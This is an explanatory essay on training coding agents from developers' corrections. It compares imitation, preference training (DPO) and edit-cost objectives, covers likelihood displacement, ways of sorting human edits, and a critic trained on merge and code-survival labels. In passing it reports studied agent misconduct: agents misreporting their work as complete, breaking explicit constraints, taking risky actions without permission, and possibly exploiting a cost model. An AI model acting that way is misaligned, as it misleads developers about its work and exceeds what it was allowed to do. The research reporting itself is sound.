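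The second term penalises drift from the old model, as in CoRAL. Here the agent receives only a prediction of how much the maintainer would change, not her code. It can cap the retries in its own way, but it also has to learn that the cap was the problem.

A cost model can be badly wrong about unusual patches, and an agent could learn to exploit that. In their theory, Misra and colleagues therefore assume a cautious version of *f* that returns the highest cost predicted by any model consistent with the data. This version is impractical to compute, and they never ran the method.

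### Edits are supposed to lead to one best answer

The theory behind imitation and preference training needs an assumption about the people who make the edits. Let q(y′ | x, y) be the probability that a person who receives answer *y* turns it into *y′*, and let π* be an ideal model, which favours answers that people edit little. Misra and colleagues assume that

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x)

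Suppose the ideal model is 20 times as likely to write the capped upload code as the endless version. Then a person who receives the endless version must be 20 times as likely to change it to the capped one as the other way round. Misra and colleagues also assume that, whatever the draft, the person has at least some fixed chance γ of producing the single best answer, *y\**:

q(y* | x, y) ≥ γ > 0

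Together these assumptions guarantee that editing closes part of the gap between the agent's answers and the ideal model's:

gap after editing ≤ (1 − γ) × gap before editing

If γ is 0.3 and the gap is 0.8, one round of editing reduces it to 0.56 or less, and a second round to 0.39 or less.

The first equation only approximates how real editors behave. Taken literally, it implies that people occasionally put the endless retry back. A maintainer usually starts from the draft and changes as little as she can, but the paper's example of an editor who satisfies the equation ignores the draft and either writes the best answer or picks one at random.

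The definition of "best" is also a bit worrying for code, because an answer that people never edit counts as best even if they left it alone only because nobody noticed the bug.

### When the correction answers a different request

A more serious problem is that the agent and the editor have to work from the same *x*. The upload maintainer also followed the audit-log rule, *z*, so her edits moved the code towards the best answer to *x* and *z* together. The training example contains only *x*, so all three objectives train the agent to add logging to a task that never mentions it.

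A hidden requirement isn't always harmful, though. The simulated users in Misra's experiments also had preferences they never told the model, but each preference applied to every document of a certain type, so the model could learn to infer it. If every upload tool at a company needs audit logging, an agent trained on that company's corrections should learn to add it. The requirement becomes a problem when nothing in the request or the code shows which projects need logging.

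The problem can be in the developer's request. *Prompting LLMs for Code Editing* (Nam, Omran and colleagues, 2025), a study at Google, examines a tool that lets developers select code and type a short instruction. In one case, a developer wrote "simplify this", wanting more compact code with the same behaviour, but the model's simplification changed what the code did.

The researchers took edits that had disappointed developers and used later snapshots or developer feedback to find the code the developers eventually wanted. They then used that code to improve the instructions. With the improved instructions, the model produced code equivalent to what the developers wanted for 59.72% of the disappointing edits. So the model could often write the desired code, but the original instructions had left something out.

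That figure is probably too high as an estimate of missing requirements, because an instruction written with the answer in view can dictate the code. A second tool, which had to infer the missing information from the surrounding code, improved about 27% of the disappointing edits, so a model can recover some of what developers leave out. Coding agents also tend to get longer instructions than "simplify this" and can search the whole project, so fewer corrections to their code should depend on unstated requirements.

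Sometimes the record contains no better answer. In *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026) followed what 1,141 developers did with AI suggestions they had accepted. In 21% of cases, the first edit removed the suggestion. A preference pair made from such an edit would have a blank preferred answer.

### When each objective should win

Misra and colleagues prove a separate guarantee for each of the three objectives. In each guarantee, a model counts as better if people edit its answers less, with a penalty for drifting from the old model.

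| Objective | Should do well when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | People fix nearly everything, or the old model was already close to ideal | Copies whatever people leave unfixed |
| Preferences | The pairs cover the kinds of answers the new model might give | Needs far more data as the new model moves away from the old one |
| Edit cost | The cost is easy to predict, and the old model sometimes writes good answers | Depends on the cost model |

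For imitation, the guarantee is roughly

error ≤ ε + constant × (1 − γ) × D

where *D* is the gap between the old model and the ideal one. More data shrinks ε but not the rest. If maintainers always fix the endless retry and never bother with a confusing error message, an agent that imitates them will keep writing the confusing message, even after a million examples.

The guarantee for DPO has no such leftover term, because it only requires the corrected patch to be better than the original. But the pairs have to be informative about the code the new model will write. For example, a thousand corrections to retry limits won't help much if the agent starts splitting uploads into parallel streams.

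For edit cost, the amount of data needed depends on how often the old model already gives good answers. Part of the requirement grows with the average of (π*/π_ref)² over the old model's answers, where π* is the ideal model and π_ref is the old one. If the ideal model always gives one particular answer, this average is 100 when the old model gives that answer 1% of the time, and 2 when it gives it half the time. The guarantee doesn't assume that edits lead towards the best answer, which makes it attractive for messy human data, but every edit still counts as a fault.

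These are all upper limits on how badly a method can do, so they suggest which method should do best but don't prove that it will.

### Summaries and emails edited by a language model

In the experiments, a small Llama model wrote 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails, and a larger Qwen model simulated the user who edited them. The Qwen model had a hidden list of preferences for each type of source document, such as "structured, straight to the points, respectful, professional greeting and closing". A *full* editor applied the whole list, while a *partial* editor applied a random selection from it each time.

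The researchers then tested the trained models on 200 new tasks, always with the full editor. The score is the edit distance divided by the length of the model's answer, so lower is better and a score above 1 is possible:

| Training method | Summaries, full edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, full edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
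| Preferences (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

The combined method adds the imitation objective, with a weight λ, to the DPO objective:

maximise log σ(βm) + λ log π(y′ | x)

It was by far the best method on summaries. On emails, plain DPO beat imitation with both kinds of editor and clearly beat the combined method when the training edits were partial. The pattern was mostly the same when the researchers replaced the Qwen user with a Llama one at test time.

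The imitation results on summaries fit the theory, since imitation was much better than no training when the edits were full and barely better when they were partial. But the theory doesn't explain why DPO did better with partial summary edits than with full ones, or why training with DPO on the full edits made the model worse.

A likely cause is that DPO training partly broke the model. The DPO and combined models both tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, so the researchers cut off every method's answers where repetition began. The 1.08 may reflect unstable training more than the value of preferences. The researchers also chose each method's settings to maximize the probability the model gave to held-out corrections, which is the goal of imitation, not of DPO.

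Misra and colleagues also tried keeping all the trained models and switching between them during the test, based on which one's answers needed the least editing. In each of the four settings, this was on average at most 0.09 worse than the best method. That's useful if a company doesn't know in advance how thorough its editors are.

None of these tests involved code or human editors. The simulated users worked from a fixed list of preferences, so the experiments built in something close to the theory's main assumption. We can infer very little from these results about maintainers who change their minds, miss bugs or have a new requirement.

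There is some evidence from human corrections, but it comes from translation. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) trained a model on machine translations that people had corrected, 7,000 into German and 9,290 into Russian. It used a close relative of DPO that aims for a fixed margin between the corrected and original versions. Training the model to imitate the corrections made them more probable, but it also made the faulty originals more probable because the two were so similar. Preference training alone made both less probable for German.

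Imitation followed by preference training worked best. On the German test set, the untrained model gave the corrected version the higher probability in 58% of pairs. Imitation alone raised this to 62%, and adding preference training raised it to about 70%. Scores on automatic measures of translation quality also improved.

Translation is an easier case than code because the editor and the model work from the same source text. A translator rarely adds a paragraph to satisfy a rule that the source never mentioned.

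### Why nearly identical patches are hard to compare

The upload patches share 30 lines. Suppose the first difference comes at line 11. The ten lines before it have the same probabilities in both versions, so they cancel out of the DPO margin. The other 20 shared lines appear after slightly different code, so they don't cancel exactly. DPO pushes their probability up in the good patch and down in the bad one, although nobody objected to them.

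DPO also cares only about the margin between the two patches. With β at 0.1, these two outcomes have the same loss:

| Change in log-probability | Merged patch | Agent's patch | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended result | +15 | −15 | 30 | 0.05 |
| Both patches fall | −20 | −50 | 30 | 0.05 |

In the second case, training has made the merged patch about 500 million times less probable, though this is a drop of only about 4% per token over its 480 tokens. The lost probability goes to other patches, and the training data doesn't control which ones.

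Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement*. In a tiny experiment, they trained a model to answer "No" rather than "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 in the worst case, and "Yes" became more likely. In a more realistic experiment, they trained a Llama model to refuse unsafe requests, using preference pairs that mostly contained two refusals, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

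Pal and colleagues, who proposed the DPO-Positive variant in 2024, suggested that the problem comes from pairs with only a few edits between them. If so, corrected patches would be especially vulnerable, because they often differ from the original by only a few edits. But when Razin and colleagues sorted pairs from general chat data by edit distance, edit distance didn't predict the fall. A score based on the model's internal representations of the two answers predicted it very well. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also attributes the problem to similarity in meaning.

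It's unclear what this implies for code, which Razin and colleagues didn't test. In their data, the rejected answer in high-scoring pairs was often longer than the preferred one. If the same holds for patches, a maintainer who shortens a bloated patch creates a riskier training pair than one who adds missing lines. *TAB-PO* (2026), which deals with structured records where one wrong label can spoil the result, still treats small edit distance as a problem. It warns that the margin can improve while rare but correct tokens become less probable.

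An imitation term, as used in DPO-Positive and Misra's combined method, directly trains the model to make the preferred answer more likely. In Razin's refusal experiment, adding this term prevented the drop in refusals, but discarding the most similar pairs raised refusals further. Discarding is less practical for human corrections, because most of them are similar to the original by design.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IterPref*, found a better approach for code. In one of their examples, a function for the sample variance divides by the number of values when it should divide by that number minus one. Nearly everything else in the function is fine. Their method still rewards every token of the correct version, but it penalises only the changed lines of the faulty one:

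penalised part = Σ over tokens in changed lines of log [π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)]

They built 59,302 pairs by having a model write a function and then debug it until it passed its tests. These are the average scores on nine coding measures for two models that are now very old:

| Training | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | CodeQwen1.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 49.3 |
| DPO | 45.5 | 47.0 |
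| DPO plus imitation | 43.6 | 46.0 |
| DPO on changed lines only | 48.8 | 52.5 |
| DPO on changed lines only, plus imitation | 49.9 | 52.3 |

Plain DPO gave no benefit on average. Adding imitation made results slightly worse, although it had helped with Misra's summaries. Penalising only the changed lines improved both models by about 3 points. For the upload patch, this would avoid penalising the agent's 30 good lines.

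However, Wu and colleagues had cleaner pairs than code review can supply. They removed pairs that differed only in formatting, comments or variable names, and a failed test showed that the original was wrong. A maintainer's changes can include 6 lines where she only changed a name, and the method would penalise the original versions of those lines as much as the 4 that caused the bug.

### GitHub's failed attempt with pull requests

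Copilot's next edit suggestions feature predicts what a developer will change next. GitHub trained the first version of its model on ordinary internal pull requests, and that version did worse than a general model with no such training. It tended not to edit unfinished code or the line a developer was typing, and it often suggested nothing.

GitHub's engineers identified four problems with the data:

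- Pull requests show the final code without the steps that led to it.
- They don't record the order of the changes.
- They contain almost no examples where the right choice is to leave the code alone.
- They leave out edits that developers started and abandoned.

The team then recorded editing sessions from volunteers inside the company. Training a model to imitate those sessions produced the first one that beat the general models, and a smaller, carefully selected dataset worked better than a larger one. Later the team added reinforcement learning, using a large reasoning model as the grader, because imitation couldn't teach the model what a bad suggestion looks like.

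GitHub hasn't published the scores from the failed attempt, and the result only partly applies to coding agents, because an agent that submits a whole patch doesn't need to predict what a developer will type in the next two seconds. The lack of examples where code should be left alone is more relevant, because agents sometimes change code that nobody asked them to touch, and a dataset made entirely of changes won't discourage that.

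Zed, which makes a rival code editor, had a similar experience. Its *How We Developed Zeta2* explains that committed code was too clean, even after a language model had tried to reconstruct the typing behind it. Zed now records the situation in which a developer needed a suggestion, asks Claude Sonnet 4.6 what the next edit should be, and trains its own model on that answer instead of on what the developer went on to write.

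In the talk *How We Built Zeta2*, Kunkle (2026), the engineer who leads this work, describes an experiment with "settled" code, which Zed saves once the developer has left an area alone for ten seconds. This code is a noisy signal because the developer may have changed their mind by then, or an agent may have rewritten all of it, so a suggestion that was sensible when it was made can look wrong.

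Zed works around this by using the settled code to choose among a model's own predictions. The model makes about 50 predictions for the original situation. If none is close to the settled code, the example is probably noise. If some are almost right, Zed can train on the closest one.

This could work quite well for corrected patches. If an agent wrote 50 new versions of the upload code, the closest to the maintainer's might be one with a cap on retries. It probably wouldn't include the maintainer's audit logging, because the agent had no reason to add it. The correction would still help select the better patch, without teaching the agent a requirement it couldn't have known. But simple text distance might also select a version with the maintainer's variable names and no cap, and the method can't teach the agent anything it never produces by itself.

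### Few published cases use developers' own corrections

Preference training for code is common, but the preference pairs nearly always come from machines. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) lists earlier projects that ranked code with tests written by GPT-4 or with a model's own checks. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) describes several newer methods that focus on particular tokens or lines, and another that uses self-generated pairs. Neither overview mentions a project that trained on developer-corrected patches.

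Companies haven't published much either. JetBrains' *Mellum How We Trained a Model to Excel in Code Completion* (2025) describes some pairs made by spoiling good code, for example by replacing it with a placeholder, and others ranked by a model. Zed (2025) used DPO on about 150 selected examples to stop its first model from making random insertions and deletions, but didn't explain where the better and worse answers came from. In *We Rebuilt Zeta from the Training Data Up* (2026), Zed announced that it was testing DPO again but gave no results. Google combined its logs of engineers rewriting AI edits, described earlier, with other training data, so the logs' separate effect is unknown.

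Some neighbouring fields lack even a basic comparison between imitating a correction and using it as a preference. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) gives a DPO loss that prefers an editor's replacement for a faulty reasoning step over the model's original. Both answers begin at the point of failure, so they leave out the shared text before it. But the paper trains by imitation and leaves the comparison for later.

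The work by Liang and colleagues is the closest thing to a public test on developers' corrections. Their dataset contains 53,614 pairs of AI-written code before and after developers changed it. They trained six small models to predict the final version from the AI's code and the developer's first edit. The training improved the models, but they still did worse than much larger models without it.

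The improvement was smallest for edits that changed what the code did. On 15 test problems that the researchers wrote, similarity to the correct answer rose by only 0.07 for those edits, compared with about 0.3 for customisation and quality fixes. The test was very small, but the result makes sense if many changes in behaviour depend on information that only the developer has. All of this training was imitation, and the models' input included the developer's first edit, a hint that an agent writing a new patch wouldn't have.

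## Which human changes correct an agent's mistake

When a trainer marks an edited patch as better than the agent's original, the agent takes the blame for every line that a person changed. But there are at least four reasons to change an agent's code:

- It contains an error, so it doesn't work properly.
- It ignores an instruction in the request.
- The person now wants something new, or more than they asked for.
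- The person would rather have it written another way.

Of the 28 lines that the maintainer changed in the upload code, 9 (32%) correct an error, 12 (43%) rename variables to suit her taste, and 7 (25%) meet the new requirement for audit logging. The agent left no instruction unmet, though it would have if the task had said to stop after five attempts. So about two thirds of the changed lines don't correct a mistake by the agent.

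It's fair to penalise the agent for an error, or for failing to follow an instruction included in the training example. The other two reasons for editing don't fit the previous section's assumption that all edits lead towards one best answer to the original request.

The reason for an edit can change even when the edit stays the same. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev et al., 2026) describes a developer who wanted Copilot to use the term "File" instead of "FileObject". When the developer assigned the issue to Copilot again, it made the same choice, so the developer rewrote the issue's title to make the name clear. Copilot still used the wrong name on its third attempt. The issue didn't mention the developer's preference at first, but by the third attempt it was an instruction that Copilot hadn't followed.

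### Most fixes to the same files don't correct the agent

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues made a careful attempt to separate corrections from other changes, using follow-up fixes. They had 4,505 merged agent pull requests that they could track for a full 30 days. For each one, they searched for later pull requests that met four conditions:

- The project merged it within those 30 days.
- AIDev's labels classed it as a fix.
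- It changed at least one of the same files.
- At least one shared file was more than boilerplate, such as a changelog.

Of the agents' pull requests, 1,032 (22.9%) had at least one candidate, meaning a later pull request that met all four conditions. But a candidate may fix a bug that was in the file before the agent edited it.

Two of the researchers therefore read 50 pairs, each containing an agent's pull request and a candidate fix. They labelled a pair a "direct fix" if the second pull request repaired a defect or incomplete behaviour that the first had introduced or left behind. The other main labels were "related touch", for further work in the same area, and "unrelated". For the upload code, a later cap on retries would be a direct fix, audit logging would be a related touch, and a repair to a download function in the same file would be unrelated.

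The two agreed on whether a pair was a direct fix in 45 of 50 cases. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Their kappa was 0.77, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 57% agreement. With all three labels it fell to 0.60.

Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether each of the other 2,510 pairs was a direct fix. On a new sample, its kappa with a human was 0.78, and 27 of the 30 fixes it had accepted were correct (90% precision). Of the 4,505 pull requests, 203 (4.5%) had a verified fix, or 4.1% after adjusting for the judge's false positives. Using the four conditions alone would have overstated the number of corrections by a factor of five.

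The judge may also have missed many fixes. At least 14 of the 50 hand-labelled pairs (28%) were direct fixes, but the judge accepted only about 10% of the remaining pairs. The paper doesn't explain how the 50 pairs were chosen, so they may have contained more fixes than usual. The precision check covers only the pairs that the judge accepted, so it can't show how many fixes the judge missed.

Over the same period, verified fixes followed 3.68% of 2,012 pull requests by agents and 2.34% of 4,063 by humans. To allow for differences between projects, the researchers compared agents and humans within each of 218 projects and combined the results. The odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for humans' (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

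Agents' code therefore probably needed fixing more often, but the gap could be quite small. The comparison doesn't account for the kind of task, which may have differed between agents and humans. It also covers agents from the first half of 2025, so I wouldn't apply the 1.62 to current ones.

### Agents write most of the fixes

The same agent that wrote the original pull request opened 69.6% of the verified fixes. People opened 27.4% and other agents 3.0%. The share of cases that agents fixed themselves varied a lot, with Copilot at 95% and Codex at 59%. These percentages don't measure who noticed the problem, and a developer may well have found the bug and told the agent to repair it.

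A trainer who kept only human-written changes would lose nearly three quarters of these fixes, and many of the remaining changes wouldn't be corrections. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) followed 508 files that agents created in 100 projects. People made 83.21% of the 1,543 later commits to those files, but an automatic classifier labelled only 11.73% of all the commits as bug fixes, compared with 21.78% as new features. Some of those bug fixes probably repaired code that people had added later.

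*Humans Integrate, Agents Fix* (2026) found a similar division of labour in pull requests that refer back to an agent's earlier one. Agents made a fix in 68% of cases and people in 41%. People more often added or updated something (48%, against 27% for agents).

### Changes made before the merge

All of these changes came after the merge, whereas fix-up commits come before it. The labelling method also works well for fix-up commits, since a judge can compare the commit with the agent's patch and decide whether the commit repairs a defect. The search conditions don't help identify corrections, because a fix-up commit is by definition in the same pull request and usually touches the same files.

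The 4.5% figure doesn't apply to fix-up commits either, because it counts only problems that survived review, and fix-up commits also include fixes for problems that reviewers caught. The judge's 90% precision could also change, because it depends on the share of changes that are real corrections.

Some evidence suggests that heavy revision before a merge is a sign of real problems. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared pull requests within the same project, adjusting for the number of files, and found that a pull request with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of a verified follow-up fix. But a difficult task could cause both the extra commits and the later fix, so this doesn't show that the extra commits were corrections.

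Estimates of how often people add fix-up commits to agents' pull requests differ widely. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* found commits by reviewers in 28 of 364 merged pull requests (7.7%), and 16 of those 28 pull requests were Copilot's. Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026), in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, report developer changes in 28.3% of merged pull requests from core developers and 23.5% of those from less involved developers. They counted every commit without an agent's marker as human, so some of these changes may come from Codex, which rarely marks its commits.

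Several studies have also classified what the commits do. Cynthia and colleagues read 360 commit messages and found that core developers mostly restructured the agent's code and improved its documentation, while other developers mostly fixed bugs and restructured code. Watanabe and colleagues found documentation changes in 29.0% of the revised Claude Code pull requests and restructuring in 27.1%, alongside the bug fixes and style changes covered earlier.

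These categories don't show why someone made an edit. A documentation change could carry out an instruction that the agent ignored, or it could be something the reviewer had just thought of. One developer in Watanabe's sample changed a version number from "alpha01" to "alpha02" for a new release, which didn't really correct a mistake. The people labelling these revisions agreed on only 64.1% of the labels, even though they didn't have to judge the reasons for the edits.

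One pull request can contain several kinds of change. In an example from Cynthia and colleagues, a developer followed Copilot's work with 19 commits that added 1,154 lines and deleted 1,126. He fixed type errors, cleaned up the style, adjusted imports and undid one of Copilot's commits. A single label for the whole pull request would be useless for training, so a trainer would have to split up the changes first, as Meta's annotators did by hand.

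Sohail and colleagues come closer to classifying reasons. They read 20 Copilot pull requests and sorted the developers' requests for further work. The four most common types nearly match the four reasons:

| Type of request | Number | Closest reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a failure that the agent caused or should have noticed | 6 | Error |
| Finish the task, or correct a misunderstanding of it | 6 | Unmet instruction |
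| Meet a requirement that wasn't in the issue | 8 | New requirement |
| Use a simpler, cleaner or different design | 8 | Taste |

In one example of an unmet instruction, Copilot edited a script instead of the configuration file that the issue named. In one example of a new requirement, the issue asked for a version update, and the developer then also wanted integration tests. The last row fits less closely, since a simpler design can be better by any standard.

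By this count, 12 of the 28 requests were about mistakes. The researchers picked the 20 pull requests to illustrate different patterns, so the proportion is only a rough guide.

### What developers complain about

Coding sessions provide much more evidence about reasons, because developers often explain what went wrong. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to what the agent had done. An episode can belong to more than one class:

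| Complaint | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% | Kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told it not to |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | Added infinite scrolling instead of separate pages |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | Declared a feature complete when a database column was missing |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | Added a test that expected the wrong year |
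| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | Blamed outdated settings for errors in the current code |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.20% | Changed a slide's layout when the developer only wanted an explanation |
| Ran a faulty command | 2.87% | Used Bash syntax in PowerShell |

Unmet instructions are the biggest group, at more than twice the share of faulty code. Misread requests are harder to classify as agent mistakes, because in 44.10% of those episodes the developer had left an important gap in the request, so the correction partly supplied a new requirement. In the scrolling example, the developer had only asked whether they could "paginate", so the agent had to guess.

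Bugs are probably more common than the table suggests. Tang and colleagues could only count problems that a developer mentioned, and people often fix small bugs in their editor without saying anything. Fix-up commits can capture some of those repairs, but they won't show that an agent falsely claimed to have finished or kept asking for confirmation.

The mix of complaints is also changing. Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes per user message fell. The share involving faulty code shrank, while the share involving broken constraints and false reports grew. Agents seem to be improving faster at writing working code than at following instructions. If this continues, a trainer who looks only for bug fixes will miss more and more of what people want to correct.

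### Five ways to sort the edits

The simplest method is to link each edit to a review comment. In the upload pull request, this separates the three groups of lines, because each has its own comment. But the audit logging matches its comment as closely as the bug fix does, so someone still has to read the comments to judge why each edit was made.

Many edits also have no comment. Sohail and colleagues found 2,729 merged Copilot pull requests in which nobody had given the agent any feedback, and 38% of them contained commits by developers. In one, the developer added functionality and removed a redundant return statement that Copilot had written. Developers may have left comments for colleagues in some of these pull requests, but a trainer can't count on that.

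Another option is to check the human's edit against the original request. This works well for identifying instructions the agent didn't follow, and it should also identify many edits that add new requirements. The trainer needs the request as it stood when the agent started, because developers sometimes rewrite the issue later. The trainer can often recover that version for Copilot, because Copilot copies the issue into the pull request's description and GitHub keeps the earlier versions.

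Comparing a human's change with the original request can misclassify corrections, because people leave out requirements they consider obvious. Someone who asks for upload retries is unlikely to add "don't retry forever." If a trainer treats everything absent from the request as a new requirement, a cap on retries is grouped with real additions such as audit logging, even though the cap corrects a mistake. The trainer also has to decide what any competent programmer would have done without being told, and can't determine that from the request alone.

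Tests can show whether an edit changed what the code does. Suppose a maintainer makes an agent's code handle a dead server, renames its variables and adds audit logging. Renaming the variables wouldn't affect any test of behaviour, so tests can separate edits made for taste from the other two. But tests for the dead server and for audit logging would both fail on the agent's version and pass on the maintainer's, so they can't show that the first edit corrected an error and the second added a new requirement.

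A trainer may not have suitable tests. Cynthia and colleagues found that 19.1% of the agent pull requests merged by less involved developers, and 11.2% of those merged by core developers, had no automated checks. Tests can also be wrong. In the faulty test from Tang's study, the agent expected a function to return 1961, but the function correctly returned 1936. A trainer who relied on that test would have penalised good code.

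A model judge is the most flexible method because it can read the request, both versions and any comments together. It does reasonably well on narrow questions, such as the 0.78 for direct fixes. When Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared the judge with a human on three labels instead of two, kappa fell to 0.46. Sorting edits into four reasons could be even harder.

Tang and colleagues had a similar experience with GPT-5.4. It first extracted 29,896 episodes, and a second pass discarded 46% of them. In many of the discarded episodes, the model had flagged the agent's behaviour although the developer hadn't complained. In others, it had flagged the agent for not doing something that might have happened outside the log. After filtering, 93% of a sample of 200 episodes were genuine. The judge's labels matched the experts' on what had gone wrong in 84% of cases, but on the cause in only 72%.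 The two experts agreed on the cause just 65% of the time, so a better model may not solve the problem.

The last method is to ask the person who made the edit. Only the maintainer knows for certain whether she had the audit-log rule in mind when she assigned the task. However, people may blame the agent for gaps in their own requests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers who use coding agents, and 65% of respondents said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction. The session logs suggest that some of those misunderstandings began with an incomplete request. Asking also takes the developer's time, and those who answer may not be typical.

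It would make sense to combine these methods and ask developers only about cases the other methods can't settle. For the upload code, tests could separate the 12 lines of renaming from the other 16. The request mentions neither a cap nor logging, so the trainer could ask the maintainer whether the agent should have known to make each change from the task and the code it could see. She would presumably answer yes for the cap and no for the logging. None of these studies tried this, so it's unclear how often developers would answer or how reliable their answers would be.

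## A critic trained on merges and on surviving code: OpenHands

Counting how many of the agent's lines remain is faster than working out why a person changed each one. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tries this on real conversations with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The paper trains a *critic*, a model that reads a record of an agent's work and predicts how good the work is. Some versions of the critic learned from merge labels and others from code survival, so the two signals can be compared on the same agent's work.

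### From a conversation to a survival score

A merge label covers a whole pull request, but several conversations can contribute to it, and each may contain many requests to the agent. Wang and colleagues therefore cut every conversation into *segments*. A segment starts with a user's message, includes everything the agent does in response, and ends when the agent signals that it has finished.

The researchers then had to work out which segment had produced which commits. Git prints an identifier for each commit it creates, so they searched the agent's logs for these identifiers and matched them to the commits in the pull request. If the evidence was ambiguous, they gave the segment no survival label.

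For the remaining segments, they added up the lines from all of the segment's commits:

survival = lines still in the final merged patch / lines added or modified

For the upload patch, that gives 30/40 = 0.75. The result would be 36/40 = 0.90 if the only lines counted as lost were the 4 that the maintainer replaced because of the bug.

The formula ignores everything people add. That's fair for the audit logging. But if the agent had written only half of the upload feature and the maintainer had written the other half in new lines, all of the agent's code would still be there, so its unfinished work would score a perfect 1.

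A line counts as surviving if the merged patch has the same text in the same file. A line moved within its file therefore still counts as surviving, but renaming the file before the merge makes all of its lines count as lost.

### Outcomes for a few segments, behaviour for all of them

The dataset contains 151,837 segments from 38,241 conversations. Only 9,750 segments (6%) have a merge label and 5,349 (4%) have a survival label.

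To learn from the rest, the researchers had OpenAI's o3 model check every segment for 24 features. Thirteen describe problems with the agent's behaviour, such as skipping tests or misunderstanding the request. Nine describe the user's reply, including its mood and whether it corrects the agent or asks it to undo something. The last two cover infrastructure failures. The researchers gave o3 the agent's work and the user's next message, if there was one, but not whether the code had survived or been merged.

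The critic, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, learned to predict both these features and, where one existed, the outcome. This is also a way to train on written criticism, because a user's complaint becomes a label for the work that prompted it.

The critic's training data also included 4,238 attempts at practice tasks from SWE-Gym, which have automated tests. Another 4,266 training segments had a survival label, so only about half of the outcomes for the survival-trained critics came from human decisions.

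The researchers also checked how the features related to success. On SWE-bench, attempts that o3 marked as incomplete succeeded 21 percentage points less often than others. In real use, such attempts succeeded about as often as others (1 point more). One possible reason is that people finish incomplete patches themselves, which neither a merge label nor a survival score would show. Some bad behaviour was associated with slightly higher success in real use, including repeating a failed action (6 points) and taking risky actions without permission (5 points). Attempts with a request to undo something succeeded 13 points less often.

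These differences may partly reflect the kinds of tasks, and the paper does not report checking o3's labels against human labels. Still, real-world outcomes seem a rather weak measure of how well the agent worked.

### Comparing the two labels

The researchers measured how well each critic predicted outcomes using *AUC*, short for "area under the curve". Suppose we pick one successful segment and one unsuccessful segment at random. The AUC is the probability that the critic gives the successful one a higher score. A critic that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. These are the results on real segments held out of training, with the best version of the survival critic in the bottom row:

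| What the critic learned to predict | Merge label | Code survival |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome only | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| The outcome and the 24 features | 0.58 | 0.69 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that survival is the better signal because, with the features added, the survival-trained critic scored 0.69 and the merge-trained critic 0.58. But the best merge-trained critic reached 0.64, and without the features the two labels performed about equally. The paper doesn't explain why adding the features made the merge critic worse and the survival critic better. The 0.69 is also the best result from three survival-trained critics with features, while only one merge-trained critic had them. By a standard approximation, each AUC has a margin of error of about ±0.03, or more because many test segments come from the same conversations.

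A bigger problem is that the merge critics predicted merges and the survival critics predicted survival, so the AUCs mostly show which outcome is easier to predict. An outcome can be easy to predict but useless for training, such as whether a patch contains any Python code.

Survival may be more predictable than merging because, as the researchers suggest, it depends less on factors outside the agent's control, such as reviewer availability. Each segment also has its own survival label, whereas all the segments behind a pull request share one merge label. But a fair comparison would test both critics on the same third outcome, such as whether the merged code later needed a follow-up fix.

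### The best version ignored partial survival

*The Verification Horizon* makes a good argument for rewards with more than two values, since a yes-or-no reward can't distinguish between levels of quality. Code survival looks like a natural candidate because it can take any value from 0 to 1.

Wang and colleagues tried three ways of training on it, all with the 24 features:

| Training target | Target for the upload segment (0.75) | AUC |
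|---|---|---|
| Success only if every line survived | Failure | 0.69 |
| Success if at least half survived | Success | 0.54 |
| The survival score itself | 0.75 | 0.51 |

The version that learned the actual score did about as well as guessing. The winning version treats the upload patch the same as one the maintainer threw away completely, and would do so even if her only change had been to rename one variable.

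The 0.69 is not evidence that a graded score is better than a yes-or-no label, because the winning label is also yes-or-no. That label could still be useful because it sets a stricter standard than a merge and applies to one segment at a time.

The experiment isn't strong evidence against graded signals either. At least 69% of the segments with a survival label had a score of exactly 1, so the critic saw few intermediate values. When most scores are the same, a model can get a fairly low average error by predicting a similar number for every segment, but those predictions don't help rank the segments. Training the critic to rank pairs of segments by survival might have worked better, but the researchers didn't try it.

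The test may also have favoured the winning version. AUC requires a yes-or-no outcome, and the paper doesn't specify how much code had to survive for a test segment to count as a success. If all of it had to survive, only the winning version had trained on exactly the outcome used in the test.

### Choosing the best of eight attempts

The researchers also gave all the critics a common test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each made four attempts at the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and the critic chose one of the eight attempts at each task. The choice matters only if some attempts succeed and others fail, which was true of 148 tasks:

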